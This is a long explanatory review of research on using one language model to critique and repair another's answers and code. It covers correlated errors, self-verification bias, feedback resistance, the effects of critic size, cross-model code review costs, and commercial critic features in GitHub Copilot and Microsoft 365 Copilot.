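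The effect of post-training is easier to observe. Lu and colleagues compared Qwen models before and after it. Training in reasoning made the models better critics of other model families, but it also made them accept more of their own wrong answers and gain less from checking themselves. Models with the same pretraining thus differed in how well they could criticise. The study does not settle whether two differently post-trained versions of one base model would make good partners.

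A critic's size has two opposing effects on its usefulness. In Lu and colleagues' study, larger critics generally gave more accurate verdicts and rejected fewer right answers, though they did not always accept fewer wrong ones. But larger models are also usually more accurate, and accurate models make more similar errors. Kim and colleagues found that models of similar size agreed on wrong answers more often than models of different sizes.

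This could suggest pairing a large writer with a small critic, but a weak critic can mark correct work wrong. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking other models, it scored more accurate models too low because it marked their right answers wrong whenever its own answer was wrong. In a revision loop, such a critic would object to sound drafts, and the fixer might then break them.

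### Giving the same model a different persona

A simpler way to seek variety is to keep the same model and give it a different persona. The blogger clementzach tested this in August 2026 on about 400 short Python problems. Two inexpensive models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, wrote programs under instructions to be cautious and thorough. Each model then reviewed its own programs and the other's, once with the cautious persona and once with a creative, less conventional one. A reviewer that reported a bug also tried to fix the program.

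The odds of detecting a bug were about 1.5 times as high when the reviewer was a different model from the writer. They were about 1.2 times as high with the creative persona as with the cautious one. Each effect was statistically significant by itself, but the statistical model as a whole was not (p = 0.20), so neither effect is firmly established.

The persona result is also ambiguous because every program came from a cautious writer. The creative reviewer may have done better because its persona differed from the writer's, or because creative reviewers are better at this task. Testing creative writers too could separate these explanations.

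Neither change affected the share of programs still wrong at the end. Few reviews led to a revision that fixed a broken program or broke a working one. This is only one small test of cheap models and short instructions. A detailed persona might do more, but it can't give a model knowledge it doesn't have.

### Giving the critic new evidence

If a critic misses an error because of a gap in its knowledge, asking it again won't help much. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, works out how quickly the benefit of repeated checks declines. In this model, a system returns an answer only if it passes every check. Errors that pass the first check tend to be hard for this kind of critic to detect, so each further check removes a smaller share of the remaining errors.

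In one of Han's examples, half of the writer's answers are right, and each check accepts all the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. If the checks were independent, 99.8% of the answers that passed five of them would be right. With a correlation of 0.3 between the checks' verdicts on wrong answers, that share falls to 95.3%.

There may also be errors that no critic of this kind will catch. If a writer is right 60% of the time and the critic can't detect one in ten of its errors, then even unlimited checks leave 60 right answers for every four wrong ones, or about 94% accuracy. Han's results are mathematical and he tested them only on simulated data, but they explain why another check of the same kind can help so little. He recommends changing the model family, the type of input or the source of evidence instead of adding more checks.

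Results from *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) favour using a different model as the critic. The paper tested six small open models, which answered questions about medical images and then judged answers in new sessions without being told which model had written them. On average, the models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers. After allowing for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each writer's errors were, the odds that a model would accept a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high if the answer was its own.

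When the model's first answer was wrong, solving the problem again without seeing that answer produced the same wrong answer or a compatible one 79% of the time. A narrower question helped. If the two answers disagreed, the researchers had the model identify the smallest visible difference between them, such as which side of the body showed the finding. A new session then looked for only that detail, without seeing either answer. This test revoked 24% of the wrong answers that the model had accepted, but also 12% of the right ones.

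Jin and colleagues developed the test into a full method that used the same model at every stage. The method accepted 14.6 percentage points fewer wrong answers than the best alternative in which the model judged without seeing the proposed answer. They did not compare the method with using a stronger critic from another family, so it's unclear which would help more.

Tools can supply evidence too. A critic that runs a program's tests learns something that neither model could reliably work out from the code, even if it has the same pretraining, post-training and size as the writer. The earlier results on missing requirements also suggest that access to evidence helps, since the same Claude model found nearly all the conflicts once it could read the conversation. The evidence is useful only if it bears on the error. If no test uses negative numbers, for example, running the tests will not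 reveal a fault that appears only with negative numbers.

### When mixing models makes results worse

The harm from adding a weaker model can outweigh the benefit of its different errors. The 2025 work on Self-MoA compared combining answers from several models, known as mixture-of-agents, with combining several answers from the single best model, which is Self-MoA. In Chen's summary of the main result, Self-MoA often does better, and mixing models helps only when they are of similar quality.

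Chen's own tests on newer models support this. He had every possible group of three from his 15 models vote, so two weaker models that agreed could outvote a stronger one that was right. On the harder questions, the vote was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the best model in the group, and on the easier mix, two points less accurate.

The result changed when Chen used six models of similar accuracy. Three answers from the mixed group beat three from the single best model by an average of 2.7 points, and the advantage ranged from one to five points across all 60 ways of dividing the data. On a mathematics test where the models' errors were more alike, the advantage was two points and not statistically significant. Combining models that make different errors is therefore worthwhile, but a modest loss of accuracy can cancel the benefit.

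Larger panels have the same trouble. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A panel of *k* judges with an average error correlation of *r* carries as much information as about

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

independent judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, that is only 2.2. On this task the panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two related tasks the best member beat the panel, by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Kohli used the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

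A weak critic can't outvote a strong writer, because a critique is not a vote. The writer may ignore the critic's mistakes if it can tell good objections from bad ones, but the earlier experiments on revision showed that writers often can't. A weak critic's false alarms can then turn correct drafts into wrong ones.

Choosing among different models' answers also cannot succeed where every model is wrong. In Chen's largest test, all 67 models failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, about 5%. This limit applies to voting, to routing questions to the most suitable model, and to debates between different models that end with an answer one of them has already given. Debate can overcome the limit only by producing a new answer, and *Detection Without Correction* found that when models changed their answers in debate or self-correction, the new answer was usually wrong.

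A fixer can also produce a new answer, so Chen's limit doesn't strictly apply to revision. *Beyond Self-Checking* describes a system designed to use this advantage. Different models check separate fragments of one another's reasoning, and the system builds a new solution from the fragments that hold up. On 1,369 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, it scored 52.2%, 7.4 points above the best of its nine models. It correctly answered only three questions that every model had gotten wrong, so almost all of the gain must have come from questions that at least one model could already answer. The comparison with the best model also doesn't account for the system making many more model calls than a single answer needs.

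### Choosing a critic by testing it

Since family names are an unreliable guide, a developer can compare the models' outputs instead. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected answers by 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts, such as requests for a joke or a title. To find shared patterns in the order and structure of the text, they measured how much smaller two models' answers became when a program compressed them together. After adjusting for accuracy and for differences in meaning, they found that pairs with fewer shared patterns were less likely to choose the same wrong answer on ten other tests. The relationship was weak but consistent (average correlation −0.22).

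Differences in meaning did not predict fewer shared errors once the researchers accounted for structure. When they chose groups of five models with the most varied structure, majority votes were wrong on 11.4 of every 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally accurate groups chosen at random. Choosing models by structure could help a developer shortlist critics, but the study tested votes, not reviews.

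The better test is to give each candidate critic a set of the writer's own drafts that the developer already knows to be right or wrong. The formula for verifier gain uses only the writer's accuracy and the shares of right and wrong drafts that the critic accepts. Han points out that the wrong drafts must come from the writer that the critic will check. A critic may be good at catching planted errors, or another model's errors, and still miss the ones that this writer tends to make.

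A developer who doesn't know which drafts are right can still detect some of the errors two models share. Gorbett and colleagues gave two models pairs of opposite claims, for instance that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If both models accept both claims, they share an error, whichever claim is true. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, this method exposed 30% to 78% of their shared errors, depending on the test. It cannot expose cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent.

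## How much does a better diagnosis help the original model?

A developer can replace the critic and leave the writer to make its own repairs. If poor diagnosis limits those repairs, the same writer should repair more flaws with a better critic. This happened in a 2023 experiment, but in a 2026 experiment the size of the critic hardly mattered.

### Changing only the explanation

Olausson and colleagues ran the clearest early test, using Code Llama, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old. Running the programs showed which ones failed, so the critic only had to explain each failure, and the repair loop couldn't break a working program.

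The researchers described each run as a repair tree. The task is the root, and the writer's first programs branch from it. Each failed program branches into one or more explanations, and each explanation into one or more repairs. With *n* first programs, *e* explanations of each and *m* repairs per explanation, a full tree contains

*n* + *n* × *e* × *m* programs.

Ten programs, each with one explanation and one repair, count as 20 attempts, so the earlier comparison was with 20 fresh attempts. This count leaves out the explanations, but the trends were similar when the researchers counted tokens instead.

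On APPS, the harder of two sets of programming problems, only GPT-4 clearly did better by repairing its own programs than by writing new ones. Code Llama and GPT-3.5 mostly did not. In a further test, a stronger model explained the failures, and the weaker model used the explanations to repair its programs. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 did this for Code Llama, and GPT-4 did it for GPT-3.5. At every sampling budget, each pair did better than the weaker model did alone, whether that model repaired its programs or wrote new ones. However, the test didn't compare the pairs with the stronger model writing the programs itself, so it doesn't show that they would do better than that.

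People gave even better explanations. Sixteen participants explained 40 programs that GPT-4 had got wrong, with two people assigned to each program. GPT-4 then wrote 25 repairs from each of their explanations and 25 from each of its own.

| Difficulty of the problem | Repairs that passed, GPT-4's explanation | Repairs that passed, human explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 42.6% | 62.2% |
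| Interview | 19.3% | 45.7% |
| Competition | 3.7% | 14.7% |
| All | 33.3% | 52.6% |

Olausson and colleagues found obvious errors in 32 of GPT-4's 80 explanations and in 7 of the 80 human ones. Only two of the human explanations contained code, so GPT-4 was not simply copying a solution from them. The researchers also credit people with suggesting larger changes. But among the explanations that seemed correct, 29% of the human ones and 27% of GPT-4's suggested such changes, so accuracy is the more likely reason the human explanations helped more.

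Even with a good explanation from a human, GPT-4 failed at nearly half of the repairs, and at about 85% of those on competition problems. It may have lacked the skill to make these repairs.

Newer models can make better use of their own diagnoses. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) compared self-repair with fresh attempts in four models from 2024 and 2025. The three stronger models did at least as well by repairing their programs as by starting over, and they used fewer tokens. However, the repairs and the fresh attempts used different randomness settings, so the error messages may not explain the whole difference.

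### Judging and correcting other models' answers

Two benchmarks tested criticism on a wider range of tasks. In *CriticBench* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024), 17 models judged about 3,800 answers to questions in mathematics, general knowledge, logic and programming. Eight older models had written the answers, about 48% of which were correct.

Stronger models were generally better judges, and weaker models' errors were easier to spot. Some weaker models judged a stronger model's answers about as well as the stronger model judged its own, or better. So a useful critic may not need to be stronger than the writer, but this part of the test measured verdicts, not repairs.

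The models also corrected the answers, first using their own critiques and then with true verdicts, so that they changed only wrong answers.

| Model | Accuracy after correction, own critique | Accuracy after correction, true verdicts | Accuracy when answering from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 44.8% | 55.7% | 51.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 51.2% | 61.2% | 62.7% |
| GPT-4 | 70.0% | 74.8% | 74.3% |

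Accurate verdicts on the drafts raised GPT-3.5's score by ten points and GPT-4's by five. Even then, GPT-3.5 repaired only about a quarter of the wrong answers and GPT-4 about half. GPT-3.5 would have scored slightly higher by ignoring the drafts and answering the questions itself.

In *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) judged a critique by the correction that followed it, arguing that a correct verdict can come with a useless explanation. In their check of an earlier benchmark, 26% of critiques had the right verdict but were of low quality. Their own test has a weakness too. The critic also writes the correction, so a critic that is good at solving problems can make up for a poor critique.

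When six models reviewed their own answers, average accuracy fell by 1.8 to 5.1 points for five of them and rose by 3.3 points for OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini. Part of that rise may have come from the scoring program failing to read some of o1-mini's first answers. On one set of fairly easy science questions, its first answers scored only 68%, compared with 87 to 94% for the other models, and its revised answers scored 88%.

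When the models corrected other models' answers, accuracy rose from 50% to between 55 and 66%. Tang and colleagues had chosen the drafts so that half were wrong, which left far more errors to repair than in self-criticism, so the larger gain does not by itself show that correcting another model's work is more effective. Four of the six models scored lower when correcting another model's draft than when answering alone. GPT-4o, for example, scored 55.1% with the drafts and 58.6% without them.

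### A critic that knows the answer

If poor diagnosis were the only thing stopping a model from correcting its mistakes, feedback from a critic with the answer key should be enough. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on nine sets of questions with three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the latter with and without extended reasoning. After each wrong answer, the model received feedback and tried again, for up to ten rounds, with all its earlier attempts and feedback in view.

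The researchers compared three grades of feedback:

- a bare statement that the answer was wrong;
- an analysis by the writer itself, which had seen the right answer and, where one existed, a full solution;
- an analysis by GPT-4.1 mini, which had seen the same material.

A filter masked the final answer if it appeared in the feedback. Only wrong answers went back for revision, so accuracy could not fall.

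Better feedback helped a great deal, as it did in RefineBench when the feedback identified the criteria that models had failed. With GPT-4.1 mini's analysis, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on a 2024 mathematics competition, 26.7 points more than with the bare statement, though that is a difference of only eight problems out of 30. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, Llama reached 96.5%, a gain of 10.6 points.

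The writers still fell short of their target accuracy, the score they would have reached by acting successfully on all the feedback. Even the best finished 15–25% below it on the mathematics competition and 3–8% below it on GPQA. Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds.

Jiang and colleagues had another model, o4-mini, classify the errors that Claude never fixed. Depending on the task, it attributed 63% to 100% of them to "feedback resistance", meaning that the feedback was clear and accurate but Claude failed to use it. Human annotators checked a sample of these labels and agreed with 96% of them. The label covers both ignoring advice and lacking the skill to follow it, and on competition mathematics the second seems at least as likely.

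The researchers ruled out several possible causes. Writers that gave their first answers with more confidence were no worse at correcting them. Errors about famous people and places were no harder to fix than errors about obscure ones. The number of reasoning steps in a problem had little effect. Different models also got stuck on different questions.

No method closed the gap. Making the writer's output more random barely helped. Discarding answers it had already tried helped more, though on multiple-choice questions this works partly by elimination.

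Models that fail to use sound feedback can also be misled by unsound feedback. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) describes a test in which a chemistry model was told that its answer was wrong whether or not it was. The model abandoned 22 to 32% of its right answers and corrected only about 6% of its wrong ones. More detailed feedback doesn't always help. In *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026), it substantially worsened one agent's results.

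### What weak and strong fixers gain

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (September 2026), Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend measured how much outside feedback helps models of different strength fix errors. They took answers by OpenAI's o3 to 500 hard requests and had another model plant one error in each. For instance, it might reverse a condition so that an installation went ahead only if the user was *not* an administrator. Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B then tried to fix the errors. Neither had written the original answers, so the test measures how well a model uses feedback but not how it treats criticism of its own work.

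| Feedback | Errors fixed by Gemini 3 Flash | Errors fixed by Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| There is a problem | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

The two middle rows come from a smaller sample. The paper's text gives different figures for the small model (42.7% without feedback and 77.9% with full feedback), but the pattern is the same.

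About half of the small model's 32-point gain came from naming the problem and the rest from prescribing a fix, so a critic that only diagnoses would help much less. The small model gained more points mainly because it had more failures to fix. Full feedback removed about two thirds of Gemini's remaining failures and a slightly smaller share of Qwen's.

In 1,000 cases from real conversations where users had complained about an answer, feedback raised Gemini's success rate from 70% to 89% and Qwen's from 26% to 53%. Here Gemini, the stronger model, eliminated a larger share of its failures. These figures are less reliable because the automatic judge agreed only weakly with human annotators on these cases.

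The same study shows how a developer who relies on a model to compare revisions could overlook a useful critic. The researchers took cases in which Gemini had fixed a planted error only with feedback, and asked a stronger Gemini model to choose the better of the two revisions. The stronger model chose the repaired one only 54.6% of the time. It tended to reward changes of style and had trouble judging problems that the fixer could not solve without help.

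Very weak models may gain nothing from a diagnosis. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) tested code models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and found that real feedback from running the program helped no more than an uninformative placebo message. Showing the two smaller models the failed program made their next attempt worse than starting afresh. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) likewise found that critiques helped larger models more, and suggests that larger models are better at interpreting and following critiques.

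Coding agents show the same limit on longer tasks. In *Opera* (Mei, Hu et al., 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol acted as a critic for four agents as they worked, and the agents made all the repairs themselves. The critic stepped in at regular intervals and after events such as repeated errors or a claim that the task was finished. It could raise only one problem at a time and had to cite evidence for it. A separate check could reject the advice before the agent saw it. Because an agent can follow advice without solving the problem, the critic then tracked the problem until tests or visible edits showed it was solved.

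| Agent | Test | Tasks solved alone | Gain with the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | DeepSWE | 0% | 0 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSWE | 32.4% | 8.9 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 65.9% | 7.9 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | SWE-Bench Pro | 75.3% | 4.0 points |

Qwen3.5-9B gained 12.4 points on Terminal-Bench and 15.0 on SWE-Bench Pro, so it could use the advice when the tasks were not too hard for it. On DeepSWE, which consists of long engineering tasks, it solved none with or without a critic. Mei and colleagues conclude that a critic helps most when an agent can act on feedback but makes errors it cannot correct alone. Their table compares each agent with and without a critic, but does not compare them with GPT-5.6 Sol doing the tasks itself. Most of the agents also improved when they served as their own critics, so some of the benefit comes from the procedure rather than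 from a stronger model.

### Varying the size of the critic

Yang, Harris and colleagues varied the size of the writer, critic and fixer one at a time, using six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The 32-billion-parameter model filled the other two roles. The table gives the difference between the best and worst scores as each role changed. The last column gives the average benefit of the smallest critic over revision without a critique, across all writer sizes.

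| Task | Range: writer | Range: critic | Range: fixer | Smallest critic against none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning meetings | 16.0 | 9.0 | 32.0 | +9.7 |
| Summarising news | 10.0 | 8.0 | 23.4 | +4.6 |
| Logic puzzles | 8.7 | 3.9 | 13.4 | +8.0 |
| Speeding up programs | 28.0 | 4.0 | 50.0 | +9.0 |
| Adding a sentence to a story | 2.8 | 0.6 | 5.6 | +3.7 |

The first four rows are in percentage points, and the last uses a score from GPT-4. Changing the critic's size moved results by at most nine points, while changing the fixer's size moved them by up to 50. With 320 to 500 examples per task, some of the smaller differences between critics could be due to chance.

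The researchers repeated the test with four Gemma 3 models from Google. The critic again mattered least, with scores varying by at most eight points across critics. But the writer's size mattered more than the fixer's on three of the five tasks, so the fixer's very large effect may be specific to Qwen3.

A small fixer could make the work worse. In 12 of the 30 combinations of task and fixer size, the final work was worse than the original draft. In nine of the 50 harmful revisions that the researchers read, the critique was misleading, and the smallest fixer followed it while the largest ignored it. The researchers had selected cases in which the largest fixer did better, so these results don't show how often a strong fixer ignores bad advice.

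### Why quality mattered but size hardly did

The two experiments seem to conflict. Olausson and colleagues found that better explanations led to many more repairs, but Yang, Harris and colleagues found that larger critics added little. This may be because a strong fixer can find the errors itself. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86% of planted errors without feedback, so a critic had little room to help. Olausson's weaker models had more trouble explaining their own failures.

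This can only be part of the answer. Even the 32-billion-parameter fixer did better with the smallest critic than with none, so it was not finding everything on its own. A partial critique may have been enough to prompt a closer look. Yang, Harris and colleagues repeated their test with models of 14 and 8 billion parameters in the roles they held constant, and the size of the critic still made little difference.

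The tasks differ too. Olausson's critics had to explain why a program failed a test, which can require understanding the whole algorithm. Many faults in a meeting plan can be found by comparing it with the list of constraints. Yang, Harris and colleagues also left out the hardest plans and puzzles, and gave every critic worked examples. With human explanations, GPT-4 made about 1.5 times as many successful repairs on introductory problems and 4 times as many on competition problems, which suggests that a good diagnosis matters more as problems get harder. But neither team ran its critics on the other's tasks, so the effect of the task is uncertain.

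The best-supported explanation is that the larger critics did not give much better diagnoses. Yang, Harris and colleagues scored samples of critiques by hand. On the logic puzzles, 64% of the smallest critic's critiques were free of misleading advice, compared with 70% of the largest critic's. The larger critic mainly found additional errors, and the fixer did not always act on them. Replacing GPT-4's explanations with human ones improved the diagnoses much more, cutting the share with obvious errors from 40% to 9%.

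Other experiments support this distinction between size and quality. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, revised its answers using critiques from a 3.8-billion-parameter model in the same family. Its accuracy rose from 61.6% to 72.1% on instruction following and from 50.5% to 52.0% on GPQA. With a much weaker critic, Qwen3-8B solved 45 of 60 competition problems, up from 43. The researchers did not test revision without a critique, so some of these gains may come from the second attempt.

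They then compared good and bad critiques from the same small model. With the best critiques, Phi-4 found the right answer to 80.3% of GPQA questions in at least one of four attempts, compared with 74.8% with no critiques and 68.2% with the worst. This exaggerates the difference a developer could achieve, because the researchers picked the best and worst critiques by their effect on earlier answers. A critique that had led to the right answer may also have hinted at it.

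Training can improve a critic without making it larger. *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026) paired versions of a web-page writer and its critic from different stages of training. For every version of the writer, later critics led to better revisions. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) trains the critic for one particular writer and rewards it only for advice that the writer follows and benefits from.

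These results don't show whether the critic should come from another model family. Yang, Harris and colleagues never mixed families, so the small effect they found for model size isn't evidence against using a critic that makes different errors. They also allowed only one round of revision and limited each output to 700 tokens, which leaves little room for reasoning. Olausson and colleagues did mix families when they had GPT models explain Code Llama's failures, but the GPT models were also stronger than Code Llama. GPT-3.5 also improved with explanations from GPT-4, another OpenAI model, so a better diagnosis can help without a change of family.

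## Should the critic also write the fix?

A critic that finds a flaw can report it to the writer or correct the work itself. Reporting it lets the writer reject a mistaken objection, but the writer may also reject a sound one or botch the repair. If the critic rewrites the work, all its objections take effect, including the mistaken ones.

Earlier experiments contain examples of both problems. In Tanveer's olympiad test, where the critics only reported, a fresh copy of the writer rejected 18 correct answers, and the writer kept 15 of them. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* let its reviewer edit the scripts because the writer kept restoring a prohibited operation. Neither study compared the two designs on the same drafts.

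### A reviewer that returns the finished program

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* tested the rewriting design on 116 medium and hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming-contest problems with hidden tests. The two models were Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which the paper calls Codex because it ran in OpenAI's coding tool of that name. Each model solved every problem alone, then reviewed its own drafts and the other model's, making six conditions in total.

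The reviewer saw the problem and the draft but could not run the code. Its instructions were to look for bugs, missing edge cases and inefficiencies, then return a complete program, either the original if it was correct or an improved version. The reviewer gave no explanation, so the final program is the only evidence of what it diagnosed.

The paper counts the programs that each review fixed or spoiled. Dividing those counts by the number of wrong and right drafts gives the repair and breakage rates:

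| Writer | Reviewer | Wrong drafts repaired | Right drafts broken | Final passes, of 116 | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | None | – | – | 83 (71.6%) | $0.190 | 39 s |
| Codex | Codex | 21 of 33 (64%) | 6 of 83 (7%) | 98 (84.5%) | $0.312 | 68 s |
| Codex | Claude | 26 of 33 (79%) | 5 of 83 (6%) | 104 (89.7%) | $0.443 | 112 s |
| Claude | None | – | – | 106 (91.4%) | $0.226 | 86 s |
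| Claude | Claude | 3 of 10 (30%) | 3 of 106 (3%) | 106 (91.4%) | $0.389 | 136 s |
| Claude | Codex | 3 of 10 (30%) | 13 of 106 (12%) | 96 (82.8%) | $0.382 | 118 s |

Codex and Claude each repaired three of the ten errors in Claude's drafts. But Codex broke 13 drafts that were already correct, while Claude broke three, and those ten extra broken programs account for the whole fall from 106 passes to 96. Even if Codex had repaired all ten errors, the 13 programs it broke would have left it with 103 passes, three fewer than Claude.

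Breaking correct drafts at the same rate would have mattered less with a weaker writer. If Claude had broken 12% of Codex's correct drafts instead of 6%, it would have lost about ten programs but still had a net gain of 16, because Codex had left 33 errors to repair.

After adjustment for the number of comparisons, both gains on Codex's drafts were statistically significant (p = 0.001 when Claude reviewed and p = 0.02 when Codex did). The loss on Claude's drafts was barely significant (p = 0.046). The final scores of the two mixed pairs, 104 and 96, did not differ significantly. A repair rate based on ten wrong drafts is very rough.

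### What the second pass cost

Claude alone passed 91.4% of the tasks at $0.226 each. Claude reviewing Codex passed 89.7% at $0.443 each and took 26 seconds longer. The two-task difference in passes means little, but the pair cost almost twice as much without passing more tasks. In this test, a developer free to choose the writer would have done better to have Claude write the program than review Codex's.

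Replacing Codex with Claude as the writer cost about 18 cents for each additional task passed. Keeping Codex as the writer and having it review its own drafts cost about $0.95 per additional task, and having Claude review them instead cost about $1.40. The Claude review passed six more tasks than the Codex review, at roughly $2.50 for each of the six, but that difference could well be due to chance.

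Sometimes you can't choose which model writes the first draft, for example because the code already exists. In that situation, a second pass on Codex's drafts was worthwhile, and more than two thirds of the gain didn't require a second model. The experiment lacked another important baseline, in which Codex tries again without seeing its first draft.

### Why one direction helped and the other hurt

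The researchers offer two explanations. Claude spent more than twice as long as Codex on its first drafts, so it may have checked more as it wrote and left fewer errors for a reviewer to catch. Claude was also the stronger programmer, so its reviews could raise Codex's score, while Codex's reviews could mostly only lower Claude's. The researchers acknowledge that their design can't separate the effect of who reviews whom from this difference in ability.

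Extra checking by Claude would explain why nobody repaired many of its drafts. It doesn't explain why Codex broke 13 of them.

Another possibility is that the reviewers were partly solving the problems again. A reviewer that ignored the draft and wrote its own program would score about what it scores alone. Claude's 89.7% as a reviewer is close to its 91.4% as a solver, so these results don't establish that it got anything from Codex's drafts. Codex scored 82.8% when reviewing Claude's drafts, which is between the two models' solo scores and is what one would expect if Codex kept many of Claude's programs and replaced others with worse ones of its own.

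Based on individual cases, the researchers suspect that helpful reviews repair one small fault and harmful ones throw away a working design. On one problem, for example, Codex replaced a sound way of tracking a moving median with a different data structure, and the new program failed. But they did not measure how often each model rewrote, and their examples fit the pattern poorly. One of Codex's few helpful reviews of Claude replaced the whole algorithm, and one harmful review deleted a single guard condition. The paper is also inconsistent about one careful local repair, which is attributed to Claude in the discussion but listed in the table of cases as Codex reviewing itself.

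Some of the 26 repairs may not have fixed any code. In one case counted as a success for Claude, the review only removed formatting marks around the code, which had kept the scoring program from reading it. The paper presents selected cases rather than a full count, so the number of such repairs is unknown.

The instructions may have led reviewers to break working code. Every review had to end in a complete program, and reviewers never had to decide separately whether the draft needed changing. The request to look for inefficiencies also gave them a reason to change code that worked. The researchers think Codex may have changed drafts too freely. They suggest asking the reviewer to decide first whether to intervene, but they did not test that prompt.

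More importantly, the experiment had no condition in which the reviewer only reported, so we don't know whether Claude would have rejected the objections that led Codex to break its programs. The experiment also covers only one pair of models, both since superseded, with one pass of review and no access to tests. It includes only tasks on which all six conditions produced a valid program.

### Reviewers that reject correct code

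Models other than Codex also "correct" programs that are already correct. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) paired each of more than 700 programming tasks from three standard sets with a correct program and a faulty one. Five models judged whether each program met its written requirement, without running it. One prompt asked only for a yes or no, another also asked for an explanation, and the longest asked for an explanation and a corrected program whenever the answer was no.

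The table gives the share of correct programs that each model rejected on HumanEval, one of the three sets:

| Model | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% |

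Adding a request for a fix raised false rejections in four of the five models on all three sets of tasks. Llama's fell slightly each time. The longest prompt asked for the verdict before the fix, so the request seems to have made the models harsher even before they wrote a correction. This is a reason to ask for the verdict in a separate call, even if the same model will later write the fix.

Harsher reviewers did let fewer faulty programs through. On the largest set, GPT-4o wrongly accepted 19 faulty programs when asked only for a verdict and almost none with the longest prompt, but its false rejections rose from 184 to 451. This trade is riskier when the reviewer automatically changes the programs it rejects, because each of the 267 extra false rejections could then break a working program. If a person checks the rejections first, the extra ones waste that person's time.

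The models were also better at describing what went wrong than why. When they correctly rejected a faulty program, their explanations matched the known symptom, such as a wrong output, in 91 to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the set. The explanations matched the known type of bug in only 38 to 75%. In one example, a loop stopped at the wrong number, and the reviewer described this as missing logic.

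A reviewer that identifies the symptom but gets the cause wrong could still help a writer that can work out the cause. If the reviewer writes the patch, it may base the code on its mistaken theory. However, Jin and Chen did not trace the patches back to the explanations. Their bug categories also overlap, since a wrong stopping condition could fairly count as missing logic, and GPT-4o decided which explanations matched.

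The measured false rejection rates may be somewhat too high, because a short requirement can allow more than one reading, and a reviewer that objects to the reference program may be applying a defensible one. Most of the models tested are also old, but newer ones still have the problem, as the strict reviewers in *Built on Broken Assumptions* showed.

### Who makes the change in working products

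Three companies have put a separate critic into widely available products, and they have assigned the fix differently.

GitHub leaves the fix to the model that did the original work. In April 2026 it added an experimental critic called Rubber Duck to Copilot CLI, its command-line coding agent. When a Claude model runs the session, a GPT model reviews its plans, code and tests. Since May, GitHub has also offered Claude as a critic for sessions run by GPT.

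According to GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent*, the Rubber Duck critic can read the code but cannot edit it. For each issue, it describes the likely effect, recommends a specific change and reports whether the issue blocks success. The main agent then decides what to do. GitHub instructs the critic to leave out style, naming and other points that don't cause real problems, which removes one source of needless edits.

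The agent calls the critic mainly after drafting a plan, finishing complex work, or writing tests, or when it is stuck. GitHub expects the largest benefit at the planning stage, because a design fault is easier to correct before any code depends on it. In one test case, the critic found that a planned job scheduler would start and immediately exit without running any jobs. For small changes, the agent usually skips the review, which requires extra time and model usage.

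GitHub tested the pairing on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult problems from real software projects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a GPT-5.4 critic closed 74.7% of the gap between Sonnet alone and the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 alone. The announcement doesn't give the size of the gap. If Sonnet had solved 40% of the problems and Opus 44%, adding the critic would have meant about three more solved in every hundred. GitHub reports that the pair improved on Sonnet alone by 3.8% on problems that involve at least three files and would normally take at least 70 steps, and by 4.8% on the hardest.

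The announcement argues that a model reviewing itself is limited by its own blind spots, but it reports no results for Sonnet as its own critic or for GPT-5.4 working alone. The gain could therefore come from a second look of any kind, from GPT-5.4's ability, or from the two models making different errors. Sonnet with the critic still scored below Opus alone.

Microsoft has the critic write the fix too. Its Researcher agent, part of Microsoft 365 Copilot, searches the web and a company's documents and writes a report. In the Critique feature, introduced in March 2026, GPT drafts the report, and Claude checks and improves it before the user sees it, according to Microsoft's support page. GeekWire reported that Microsoft expected the two models to swap roles in future.

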